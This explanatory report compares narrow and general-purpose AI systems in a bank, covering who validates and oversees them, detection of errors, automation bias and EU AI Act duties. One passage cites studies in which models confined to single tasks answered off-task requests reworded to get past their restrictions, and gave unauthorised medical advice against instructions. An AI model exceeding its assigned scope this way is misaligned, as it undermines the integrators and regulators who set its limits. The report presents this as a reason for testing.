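# Skills and Oversight for Narrow and General-Purpose AI Systems, by Organisational Role

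## Narrow systems, general-purpose systems and the four roles

Organisations use two broad kinds of artificial intelligence. A narrow, or task-specific, system performs one task that its makers defined in advance, such as flagging possible tumours on a scan or estimating how likely a borrower is to default. A general-purpose system, such as a chat assistant or a coding agent, takes on almost any task a person can describe. Both kinds make mistakes, so someone has to find them before they do harm, and someone has to answer for any that are missed. What these people need to know depends on the kind of system and on whether they built it, fitted it into the organisation's work, use its output or decided to adopt it.

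A system is "narrow" if its range of tasks is limited, even if the system itself is complex. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) classes self-driving cars as narrow systems, although each car runs a lot of software at once. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) offers a test that fits this usage, which counts the tasks that outside users can ask the system to perform and ignores those it performs internally.

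### How developers make each kind

A bank that wants to score loan applicants can use supervised learning to train a model on its records of past loans. Each record pairs facts about the borrower at the time (income, debts, payment history) with the known outcome (repaid or defaulted), which is called the label, or "ground truth". Developers adjust the model's internal numbers to bring its outputs for past borrowers as close as possible to the labels. The finished model takes the same facts about a new applicant and returns only an estimated probability of default. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes almost all task-specific systems as products of this method.

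Before training starts, the developers set some records aside as a held-out test set. With 100,000 old loans, they might train the model on 80,000 and test it on the other 20,000. The outcomes of those 20,000 loans are on file, so the developers can count how often the model is wrong, and for which applicants, before anyone relies on it. This is the core of validation, which means testing whether a system performs well enough on the task and the cases it will be used for. The test predicts the model's error rate on new applicants fairly well as long as they resemble the old ones. However, the records cover only people the bank lent to. Nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so the test can't measure how often the model is wrong about them.

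A general-purpose model starts without a task of this kind. Its developers collect text from across the internet and train the model either to fill in words they have hidden or to predict the next word from the ones before. This is called self-supervised learning because the text itself supplies the right answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and billions or trillions of examples. During pre-training, the model acquires an internal representation of patterns in language, which Wang and colleagues give as the reason it can later perform tasks it was not specifically trained for.

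Developers then adapt this base model. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples, and in reinforcement learning, they reward good answers and penalise bad ones. The other main way to adapt a model is prompting, in which a person writes instructions in ordinary words. This involves no training, so the model's internal numbers stay the same. At the bank, an employee might ask a chat assistant to summarise a forty-page loan agreement, write a spreadsheet formula and soften a letter of refusal. One model does all three tasks, but the bank has no test set for any of them, and a correct answer means something different for each, so it is harder to test the model and to decide who should test it.

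The two methods also differ in who can adapt a model to a new task. Giving a narrow model a new task usually means collecting new data and training a new model. Wang and colleagues note that a second team can fine-tune a general-purpose model without knowing how the first team built it, and the first team need not know what the second plans to do with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars, so most organisations will adapt somebody else's model or buy a finished product.

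An AI product includes more than a model. The same report distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Companies often keep updating such systems after release, so the assistant that the bank's staff learned to use in spring may behave differently by autumn.

### What the law defines, and what falls in between

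The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation amended in July 2026, defines general-purpose AI but not narrow AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording. Article 3, point 63, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into many downstream systems. The definition mentions large-scale self-supervised training but doesn't require it. Point 66 defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on such a model and "has the capability to serve a variety of purposes", either directly or as part of other systems.

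Article 3 has no entry for "narrow". In the Act's terms, a credit-scoring product is simply an AI system, and what confines it is its intended purpose: the use, with its specific context and conditions, that the provider sets out in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation. (One word can mislead here. The Act's "validation data" serve to tune a model during development, and its "testing data" serve for the independent evaluation before release, so the bank's 20,000 held-out loans would be testing data.)

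The definition sets no numerical threshold for "significant generality". The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its 2025 guidelines gives an indicative test, which a model meets if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and they allow exceptions both ways. For example, the law firm Freshfields explains that a model that passes the computing threshold but can only transcribe speech or sharpen images falls outside the category.

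Sources differ on whether a system that uses a general-purpose model for a single task is general-purpose. Suppose the bank puts a general-purpose language model behind a form that only sorts customer complaints into eight categories. Under the European Commission's *Recital 100* page, a system containing a general-purpose model is general-purpose when the integration gives it the capability to serve a variety of purposes. The complaint sorter has one purpose, so on this reading it is not general-purpose. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) uses a simpler rule, counting any system based on a general-purpose model as general-purpose. Wang and colleagues likewise still call a general model general-purpose after someone has fine-tuned it to make predictions.

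Both readings are partly right when it comes to checking the system. The clerk who uses the sorter faces one task with eight possible answers, and the bank can test the sorter on old complaints much as it tests the scoring model. But the team that built the sorter depends on a model whose training it did not control, and which may respond oddly to a complaint in an unusual form. The system is therefore narrow in use if the bank has locked and tested it for that one task, but not if it is just a chat window with a suggested task printed above it.

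The second awkward case is the agent. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* describes the common core of the term as the ability to take in information from an environment and execute actions that may affect it. The Act has no separate category for agents, but an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system. Developers surround the model with software, known as scaffolding, that lets it use tools such as a web browser, a memory or a company database. An agent at the bank might read a complaint, look up the account, refund a fee and write to the customer. Its purpose could be as limited as the complaint sorter's, but its output is a series of actions, some of which take effect before anyone has reviewed them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives this as the reason people find it harder to intervene before a failure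 causes harm.

### Four roles in one bank

A developer builds or trains a model or system. The developer of the bank's credit score is the team of statisticians who chose the loan records and trained the model. The developer of its chat assistant is the outside company that trained the language model and built the product. The term also covers software engineers who build with AI tools, such as a programmer who uses a coding agent to maintain the bank's mobile app. Much of that programmer's job may be judging code that the agent wrote.

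An integrator fits an existing model or system into the organisation's product or workflow. One integrator connects the scoring model to the loan application form, decides what happens when an income field is empty, and sets the score below which an application goes to a person. Another links the chat assistant to the bank's internal documents, writes the instructions that precede every conversation, and decides which customer files the assistant can open. Wang and colleagues split this role into adapters, who modify a model for a domain, and integrators, who build it into an application. In a bank, the same few people often do both.

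The business user works with the output. A loan officer sees a score beside an application, decides whether to lend, and then asks the assistant to draft the letter. The senior manager, an executive or board member, decides whether the bank should score mortgages this way and whether the assistant may handle customer data. Senior managers answer to regulators and shareholders for the result. They also set how many files a loan officer must clear in a day, which limits the time for checking each one.

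These roles describe the work people do, not their job titles, and one person may hold several. In a small firm, the owner may choose the chat assistant, set it up and start using it in a single morning. General-purpose systems make it easy to take on another role without anyone noticing. A loan officer who writes a prompt that turns payslips into a table of income, and shares it with her branch, has become an integrator, because colleagues now depend on a tool that nobody has validated. She could not have repurposed the scoring model this way, because a different task would have needed data, training and a team.

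The AI Act instead sorts the parties by their legal position. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A bank that trains a scoring model for its own loans is both, and each position carries different duties. The provider of a licensed chat assistant is usually the outside company. According to the European Commission, an employer does not become the provider of a model already on the EU market by giving its staff licences for it.

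### Oversight and the ways it fails

Oversight means monitoring a system in use, judging its output, and correcting or stopping the system when needed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three arrangements. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, as when a loan officer signs off every score. A person "on the loop" monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases. A person "over the loop" sets the objectives and reviews performance in aggregate, perhaps as a member of a credit committee that compares a year's scores with a year's defaults. Assigning someone the task on paper is not enough to make any of these arrangements work. According to the same text, overseers should know they may override the system, their training should include cases where it is known to be wrong, and overriding it should not harm their careers.

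The simplest measure of success is the detection rate, the share of the system's errors that the reviewer finds. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer challenges 120, including 30 of the wrong ones. The detection rate is 30 out of 50, or 60 per cent, and the reviewer misses 20 errors. The other 90 challenges are false alarms, because those outputs were correct. The detection rate means little without the number of false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected all 1,000 outputs would reach 100 per cent and make the system useless.

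Systems raise false alarms too, for instance when fraud software flags an honest customer. Human factors research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) treats false alarms as a frequent cause of disuse, where people stop heeding an aid that would have helped them. The opposite failure is misuse, where people rely on an aid more than its accuracy warrants. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a main concern of older work on automation was a similar tension, in which people either defer to the machine or end up doing everything themselves.

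Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output even when other evidence contradicts it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, credits the term to the psychologists Mosier and Skitka. The bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, the loan officer approves a loan because the score rates the applicant as low-risk, even though the file contains a letter announcing the applicant's redundancy. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag. For example, the chat assistant leaves one clause out of its list of unusual clauses in a contract, and the officer misses it because they read only the list and not the contract. Omissions are hard to catch by reading the list, because every statement in it may be true.

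Researchers can measure the first form fairly cleanly. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes a method from a 2012 review by Goddard and colleagues, in which researchers record a person's judgment, show them the system's output, and count how often a correct judgment changes to a wrong one. This method leaves out errors of omission and people who look at the output before forming a view, as happens in many offices. A low detection rate can also have causes other than automation bias. A loan officer may miss a wrong score because they are tired, or because nothing in the file would reveal the error to anyone, and a warning about bias would not help in either case.

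### The kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on who detects the errors and who is accountable for those that go undetected. Theoretical arguments start from how developers make a system and work out which role could notice a given error. For example, a loan officer looking at a single file cannot tell whether the model underrates self-employed people as a group. Such arguments do not establish how often officers catch the errors they could notice. Laws and competence frameworks list what people in a given job should know, so they are evidence of what legislators and professional bodies expect, but not of whether people who meet those expectations catch more errors.

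Experiments can settle some of that, because the researchers plant the errors and therefore know how many there are to find. They can then calculate a detection rate and compare it across groups, for example with and without training. But experiments are somewhat artificial: a participant in a short session has no queue of customers and no job at stake, and may see wrong outputs far more often than at work. Observational studies of developers and integrators include real deadlines and colleagues, but usually lack a count of the errors that everyone missed.

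Surveys reach people who seldom take part in experiments, especially senior managers. They record what people report about their own knowledge and their organisation's controls, which may be more flattering than test results would be. Case reports, such as court rulings and incident investigations, can trace a single error to the harm it caused and to the person or body that answered for it. They cannot show how often errors lead to harm, because errors that somebody caught and corrected in time leave no such record.

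## Theory: how generality changes who must do the checking

A bank can test a credit score on 20,000 past loans before anyone relies on it, but it has no such test for a chat assistant. Wang and colleagues work out what this difference means for evaluation and legal responsibility. They write for regulators who must decide which rules made for narrow systems still work. The argument also matters for staffing, because someone further down the supply chain must do any checking that the developer cannot.

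### From a set task to a usable test

According to Wang and colleagues, a narrow system's task makes it possible for evaluation to be targeted, well scoped and reproducible. It can be targeted because the developers trained the model to predict default, so evaluators measure how well it does that. It can be well scoped because evaluators know what inputs the model will receive and what the bank will do with the output, and can check that the test covers both. It can be reproducible because a second evaluator with the same loans and the same measure of accuracy gets the same result. These properties don't guarantee a good test, since a bank could still test its score only on loans from boom years and learn little about how the score would perform in a recession.

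A model with no set task lacks these properties. Developers train a language model to predict words, but nobody at the bank needs to know how well it does this. Evaluators instead test general capabilities, such as reasoning, usually with collections of multiple-choice or yes/no questions called benchmarks. Wang and colleagues describe the relationship between such capabilities and performance on real tasks as "often quite tenuous", since the questions seldom resemble the work people give the model. For example, a high score on legal exam questions does not show that the assistant will notice a missing guarantee in a loan agreement.

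Having developers test many more tasks would solve only part of the problem, because performance also depends on what other people later do to the model. Different prompts or fine-tuning can make one model behave very differently on what looks like the same task, so a result obtained with the developer's instructions may not hold with the bank's. Wang and colleagues connect this to the "framing trap", the mistake of evaluating a technical component without the people, rules and habits around it. They consider the trap largely unavoidable for anyone who evaluates a general-purpose model in isolation, because those surroundings change with every use.

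This part of the argument is more convincing for ordinary office errors than for a few dangerous capabilities, because a developer can test whether a model gives useful instructions for making a weapon without knowing which customer might ask. Wang and colleagues themselves accept rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, for severe and plausible risks that rules about use can't handle in practice.

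They also argue that the developer and the buyer of a narrow system can foresee most of the harm it might do, because the two often build it together and both know its final use. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot foresee many of its uses. This matters in law because courts usually limit liability to foreseeable harm. They do not, for instance, hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people arrange by phone.

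Adapters and integrators also stand between the original developer and the user. Product liability law can hold everyone in the chain of sale liable and let them settle who pays, but it is harder to tell their contributions apart. Under the "component parts doctrine", a supplier is liable for harm if its part was defective, if the integration made the part defective, or if the supplier was substantially involved in the integration. Applying this test depends on being able to distinguish the part from the finished product. After a second company has fine-tuned a model and a third has built it into an application, a court has to reconstruct who changed what, and which change led to the harm. Wang and colleagues do not conclude that the original developers should escape responsibility. Those companies still control the core components, and because there are few of them, their choices affect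 everyone downstream.

### What this implies for each role

Wang and colleagues do not assign checks to job roles, so the steps from here are inferences from their argument.

The developers of a narrow system can do most of the validation themselves, because they have the labels. They need to know statistics and enough about lending to notice when the records are unrepresentative. The developers of a general-purpose model can measure capabilities and look for dangerous behaviour, but they cannot vouch for the bank's loan summaries. They can help the bank most by telling it which version they tested, with what instructions, and where it failed. A programmer who uses a coding agent knows what the code is for, so she has to write the tests that the agent's makers could not.

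The integrator's job changes the most. With a narrow system, the integrator mainly confirms that the developer's test applies to this bank's customers and that the data arrive in the right form. With a general-purpose system, the integrator may be the first person in the chain who knows both the system and the task. That person then has to collect real documents, write down the correct answers, decide what counts as an error, and repeat the test when the supplier updates the model. These tasks require evaluation skills that a bank buying a narrow system could largely leave to the developer.

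The business user of a narrow system has to recognise cases that the system was not built for, such as an applicant whose file contains a redundancy letter. A user who gives a chat assistant a new task has to do more, because nobody upstream can have tested that task and hers may be the only check. She needs to know enough about the subject to recognise a wrong answer, and she has to notice when she doesn't know enough.

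Senior managers can ask for a narrow system's error rate and which groups of customers the errors affect. No single figure would answer that question for a chat assistant, so managers need a list of the tasks staff give it, a named person to test each important task, and a decision about which tasks to forbid. They also have to decide in advance who is responsible for a failure, because the chain of suppliers may leave that unclear.

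*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns across many outputs, and from compliance oversight, which enforces regulations and contracts. In its medical example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report, a system designer watches for declining accuracy over many scans, and a compliance officer can order retraining. When the researchers applied their template for documenting oversight to a hiring system, they found that sharing the work might diffuse responsibility between the two designated overseers. Their definition also ties oversight to the use of an AI system "for a specific task", so a bank that wanted to apply it to a chat assistant would have to start by naming the tasks.

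### Counting the errors that get through

An average error rate can hide the effect of spreading a system over several tasks. For each task, multiply the number of outputs by the error rate and by the share of errors that the reviewer does not catch. Then add up the tasks:

missed errors = sum over tasks of [outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate)]

Suppose a bank has a narrow system that only reads the amounts on cheques, and a chat assistant that staff use for routine letters and contract summaries. Each produces 1,000 outputs a month. The figures in the table are invented, and the fractions are averages over many months.

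| System and task | Outputs | Error rate | Errors | Detection rate | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheque reader | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 60% | 8 |
| Assistant: letters | 900 | 0.5% | 4.5 | 60% | 1.8 |
| Assistant: contract summaries | 100 | 15.5% | 15.5 | 20% | 12.4 |
| Assistant: both tasks | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 29% | 14.2 |

Both systems are wrong 2 per cent of the time, but staff miss 14.2 of the assistant's errors and only 8 of the cheque reader's. The difference comes entirely from the summaries, where most of the assistant's errors occur and staff catch the smallest share. If staff caught 60 per cent of the errors in summaries, they would miss 8 of the assistant's errors in total, the same as for the cheque reader. If they caught 90 per cent of the errors in summaries, the total would fall to about 3.4. Generality is harmful in this example only because the assistant is least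 accurate on the task that people are worst at checking.

There is some reason to expect that combination, because people often turn to an assistant for work they could not do well themselves, and the same lack of knowledge makes its errors harder for them to see. But a system's worst errors may also be its most obvious ones, in which case detection would be highest where accuracy was lowest. We cannot tell from the formula which is more common, so finding out requires experiments with real reviewers.

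An audit can easily miss the problem, even if the auditor recognises every error. If the bank draws 50 of the assistant's 1,000 outputs at random, only about five will be contract summaries, and those five will contain fewer than one error on average. The chance that the sample includes no faulty summary is about 45 per cent. Drawing 25 letters and 25 summaries would include about four faulty summaries on average, for the same amount of work. However, the bank can only do this if it knows which task each output belongs to. Conversation logs are not sorted by task, so an integrator has to set up the categories.

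Narrow systems can be uneven too. A credit score might be very accurate for salaried applicants but poor for the self-employed, and the same formula applies with groups of applicants in place of tasks. The bank has a much better chance of finding this weakness, though, because its test records include each borrower's employment and whether they repaid. Anyone testing the assistant would first have to discover what the tasks are.

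The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but overlooking one guarantee could cost more than a year of badly written letters. A manager would therefore want to weight each task by the likely cost of an error. The formula also leaves out false alarms and correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change.

Developers mainly affect the error rate. Integrators can reduce it for a particular task and block tasks that the system does badly. The detection rate depends on users' knowledge and on the time that senior managers give them. A low detection rate can arise because users struggle to tell good outputs from bad ones, or because they are reluctant to object. Signal detection theory separates these two causes, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to oversight in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. In the invented example, staff might catch only 20 per cent of bad summaries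 because they do not understand contracts, or because they have doubts but do not voice them. Teaching them contract law would help only in the first case.

### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Someone who could recognise an error may still be unable to prevent the harm. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. They take reducing risk to be the main purpose of oversight and treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, so what is enough in one setting may not be in another. They do not compare narrow with general-purpose systems, so the comparison below is inferred from their definitions.

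Causal power means that the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores the overseer's decisions by default. A loan officer has causal power over a single decision if she can override the score, but she can't correct a model that underrates self-employed people. For that, she needs a way to report the problem to someone who can have the model retrained. The user of a chat assistant has a great deal of power over a draft letter because she can rewrite or discard it. She has much less if the assistant works as an agent and refunds a fee before she sees the case. So this condition depends more on how soon the output takes effect than on whether the system is general-purpose.

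Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose an action that reduces it. The overseer need not know everything, but may need to know about the subject and social norms as well as the system. Generality affects this condition most. The loan officer can learn one system's error rate and typical weaknesses and use that knowledge every day. The assistant's user needs different knowledge for each task and often has no error rate to guide her. Gaube and colleagues divide successful monitoring into having the relevant information, noticing it and interpreting it correctly. If a summary leaves out a clause, the user lacks the relevant information unless she also opens the contract.

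Self-control is the overseer's ability to choose a course of action and carry it through. Fatigue undermines it, and so does work so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, such as monitoring a fleet of self-driving vehicles. This is a clear risk with narrow systems because the work is repetitive, and it also arises when an organisation confines a general-purpose model to one task. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, OpenAI's o4-mini, a general-purpose model, graded students' answers. Participants had only to check the grading against a sample solution, but 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each, was not enough. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating.

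The last condition, fitting intentions, requires the overseer to want to reduce the risks while giving proper weight to other interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who appear less suitable. A loan officer with a sales target has a similar conflict when the score wrongly favours an applicant. With a chat assistant, the conflict can be more personal, because a user who turned to it to save an hour has a reason not to spend that hour checking the result. Making people justify their decisions may help, but Sterz and colleagues warn that it can backfire, because someone who must file a report after every override may leave a doubtful output alone.

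The first three conditions also affect who can fairly be blamed. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk exactly when they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. Several people can be responsible at once. On this view, naming a loan officer in a bank's procedure does not make her morally responsible for errors if she has neither the knowledge to see them nor the authority to act. She or the bank may still be legally responsible, and Sterz and colleagues caution against equating legal and moral responsibility.

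Some evidence suggests that people experience responsibility in a similar way. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than those who had one. The experiment measured perceptions, so it does not show that the four conditions improve detection. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that it will take considerable empirical research to establish how some practical measures affect the conditions.

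### The objection that use matters more than technology

Many engineers would say that the comparison so far has put too much weight on how developers make a system. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use. For a self-driving car, that includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. They call this "downstream" safety and contrast it with the "upstream" study of frontier models apart from any application. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further in *AI safety is not a model property*. They reject the idea that safety is a property of the model, an assumption they consider pervasive in the AI community. They compare trying to make a model that no one can misuse to trying to make a computer that no one can use for bad purposes.

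Wang and colleagues largely agree in their advice. They recommend that regulators generally focus on applications and consequences, because rules tied to a technology encourage people to switch to another with the same effects. For example, EU legislation singled out crops altered by recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops had similar commercial traits and may be no safer.

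Applied to oversight, the objection is that "narrow" and "general-purpose" are the wrong categories, because how the developer trained a model matters less than whether someone has fixed its use and tested it for that use. The complaint sorter is a language model, but it only chooses among eight categories. The bank can have experienced staff label 5,000 old complaints and then count the sorter's errors. This evaluation has the three properties that Wang and colleagues associate with narrow systems: it has a target, covers the complaints that the bank actually receives, and lets another team repeat the count. A credit score that the bank trained for mortgages loses these properties if a manager starts using it to choose tenants.

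The objection is right about validating a fixed task. If a sorter and a conventional classifier have both passed the same realistic test, a bank has no reason to demand more human checking of the sorter. But a general-purpose model assigned to one task can often still do others, so the restriction to that task also needs testing.

How much this matters depends on how the integrator restricts the model. If the surrounding software accepts only eight possible answers and discards everything else, the sorter can't give a customer legal advice, although it can still misfile an oddly worded complaint. If the only restriction is an instruction, the model may not follow it. *OffTopicEval* (2025) set up 20 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, as 21 single-purpose agents each. The models frequently failed to refuse requests outside an agent's job when the researchers reworded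 them to get past its restrictions. *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024) was a smaller test of two popular models. Both readily gave medical decision support of a kind that requires authorisation in the United States, despite instructions to stay within the regulator's guidelines. Newer models may follow their instructions better, but an integrator would have to test that for its own model.

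Ordinary accuracy tests can miss this kind of failure because the answer may be correct. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes an assistant in a clinical research platform meant only to answer questions about configuration and documentation. If a user asks it for a diagnosis, even a technically correct answer could breach regulations or professional norms. The framework therefore makes refusing or redirecting such requests a separate test target. In the bank's case, the integrator would need a set of complaints to measure how well the system sorts them, and a separate set of inappropriate requests to test how it responds.

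Fine-tuning does not necessarily remove the problem either. The EU's medical device rules require a provider to define, estimate, mitigate and monitor a product's risks. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that the general capabilities of a model fine-tuned for one medical task conflict with this approach. A plausible reason is that a provider can list the ways a single function might fail much more easily than it can list everything else a language model might do.

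The supplier may also change the model after the bank has tested it, and the bank may be unable to correct faults it finds. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures make sense for the model and others for the system or its deployment. Integrators can limit which files an agent opens, for example, but usually can't retrain the underlying model to stop it inventing facts.

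The objection is weakest where nobody has decided in advance what the system will be used for. Many organisations give staff a chat assistant so that they can decide for themselves what to do with it. An integrator can test the most common tasks and block a few risky ones, but cannot prepare a labelled test set for a request that no one has thought of yet. The person who typed the request must then check the answer, but may have asked because they did not know it.

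## What rules and competence frameworks ask of each role

If Wang and colleagues are right, a general-purpose system moves much of the checking from its developer to the integrator and the user. The expectations that legislators, bank supervisors and skills bodies have set out for these roles only partly follow that pattern. Their documents show what they consider necessary but not whether it works, and some of the strictest requirements are not yet in force.

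### The duty to support AI literacy

Article 4 of the AI Act covers AI literacy and applies to every organisation that provides or deploys any AI system. The Act defines AI literacy as the skills, knowledge and understanding that people need to deploy AI in an informed way and to be aware of its opportunities, risks and possible harms. The article has applied since 2 February 2025, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced its wording from 27 July 2026.

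Osborne Clarke prints the old and new versions together. The old version required organisations to do what they could to give staff, and anyone else operating AI systems for them, "a sufficient level of AI literacy". The new version requires organisations to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. Both versions require organisations to take account of these people's knowledge, experience, education and training, the context in which the systems will be used, and the people they will be used on.

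The old wording did not guarantee a result either, because an employer only had to do its best, but it did set a standard for judging the result. The amendment removed that standard. Suppose the bank gives 500 employees a chat assistant and a one-hour video about it. Before the amendment, an inspector could ask whether those employees now knew enough to use the assistant. The inspector can now ask whether a video was a suitable measure for these people and this use, and the bank can answer with its training records. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) expects compliance to mean documenting training and awareness programmes, without certifying anyone's competence. Such records would show that employees watched the video, but not whether they catch more of the assistant's mistakes.

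The European Union gives its reasons in a recital, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles. Stakeholders reported that a strict duty did not suit every type of organisation, and data indicated that it especially burdened smaller firms. The amended article also requires the European Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and a board of national representatives to recommend common objectives. National market surveillance authorities are responsible for enforcement, according to the European Commission's *AI talent skills and literacy* page.

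Neither version of Article 4 distinguishes narrow from general-purpose systems, so the difference matters only as part of the "context" that organisations must consider. The National Law Review reports that the Commission, in its May 2025 guidance, told organisations to consider their role, as provider or deployer, and the risk of each system. An employer must still work out what a particular clerk should learn.

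Interface's *An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief on the amended article, proposes three cumulative tiers. Everyone in the organisation needs a general awareness of AI and its risks, including fabricated outputs. People whose jobs require an AI system also learn its limits and typical failures, how to verify its outputs, and when to refer a problem to someone else. People who operate or oversee a high-risk system need deep knowledge of that system, including how to recognise when its performance is drifting and when to override it. The employer documents an assessment of their competence and reviews it at least once a year.

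Under this scheme, a loan officer who works with the credit score belongs in the top tier. A colleague whose job includes summarising contracts with a chat assistant belongs in the middle tier, and someone who uses the assistant occasionally gets only the general awareness training. This order makes sense if the tiers rank roles by the consequences of errors, since a wrong score can prevent a customer from getting a mortgage. Ranking by how hard errors are to find might put the contract summaries first because, unlike the score, they have no measured error rate. An employer who adopted the tiers would still have to decide how people in the middle tier can verify outputs on subjects they know little about.

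Employers also lack good ways to measure AI literacy. Interface cites a 2024 review by Lintner, who found that the validated tests were made for students and the general public, and that researchers had rarely examined more than their basic validity. Interface's brief therefore recommends against a certificate for now, because one might encourage box-ticking and untested courses.

### Oversight of high-risk systems

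The Act's detailed rules on oversight apply only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its purpose, such as assessing creditworthiness or screening job applicants, or because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device. The bank's credit score is therefore high-risk, but its chat assistant is not, as long as staff use it only for letters and summaries.

The 2026 amendment did not change the text of Article 14, which covers oversight by design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias. The provider may build some oversight measures into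 the product, such as a button that lets a loan officer override the score, and give others to the deployer as instructions, such as having a second person read certain files.

These abilities match two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. Understanding and interpreting the output are part of epistemic access, while overriding and stopping the system are forms of causal power. The article covers little of self-control beyond awareness of automation bias, and it does not cover motives, such as a sales target that may make a loan officer reluctant to override the system. It also sets no minimum detection rate, so a provider might satisfy it by making errors possible to catch, even if the bank's staff later catch few of them.

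Under Article 26, the bank, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must ensure that input data under its control are relevant and representative enough for the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system, and if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may create a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. Lewis Silkin points out that the softer wording of Article 4 leaves these duties on competence and training in place.

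A training course can't supply authority or support. A loan officer may pass every test and still lack authority because her branch manager reverses her overrides. The Act doesn't define "support", but it presumably includes time, since nobody can oversee a score properly with 30 seconds for each file. The duty rests on the bank, not the officer. In practice, the senior managers who set staffing and targets decide whether the bank can fulfil it.

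The amendment postponed all of this. The European Union explains that technical standards and national authorities were not ready for the original date of 2 August 2026. The duties on general-purpose models were not postponed, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The dates are now as follows.

| Duty under the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Article 4: AI literacy | 2 February 2025 (new wording from 27 July 2026) |
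| Article 53: information from providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Articles 14, 25 and 26, for listed uses such as credit scoring and recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14, 25 and 26, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Many existing systems will stay outside the high-risk rules even after these dates. If a provider lawfully put one unit of a given type and model on the market or into service before the relevant date, further units are exempt too, as long as the design does not change significantly. The bank could therefore keep using its current credit score for years without anyone having to meet Article 14. General-purpose products change more often, so a high-risk system built on one may lose the exemption sooner, depending on which updates count as significant design changes.

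The rules for hospitals are less settled. Some products that contain AI already have their own safety laws, and the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where those laws protect people at least as well as the Act does. It can then limit some of the Act's duties, including those in Article 14, to avoid duplication. The rules on overseeing a system that flags tumours may therefore come partly from medical device law.

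Because the Act sorts systems by purpose, its high-risk rules also leave out some that are hard to supervise. The bank's complaints agent can refund a fee before anyone reviews the case. Handling complaints is not on the list of high-risk uses, so the bank would have no duty under Article 14 or 26 to have a stop button or a trained overseer. It would still have to support its employees' AI literacy, and customers would have a right to know they were dealing with an AI system.

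### When a new use makes the bank a provider

Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives a system that was not high-risk a new purpose that makes it so. The last case expressly includes general-purpose systems. For example, if a manager tells staff to have the chat assistant rank mortgage applicants by creditworthiness, then from December 2027 the bank would have the same obligations as the maker of a credit score, even if nobody at the bank had written any code. Those obligations include risk management, testing, technical documentation and oversight by design.

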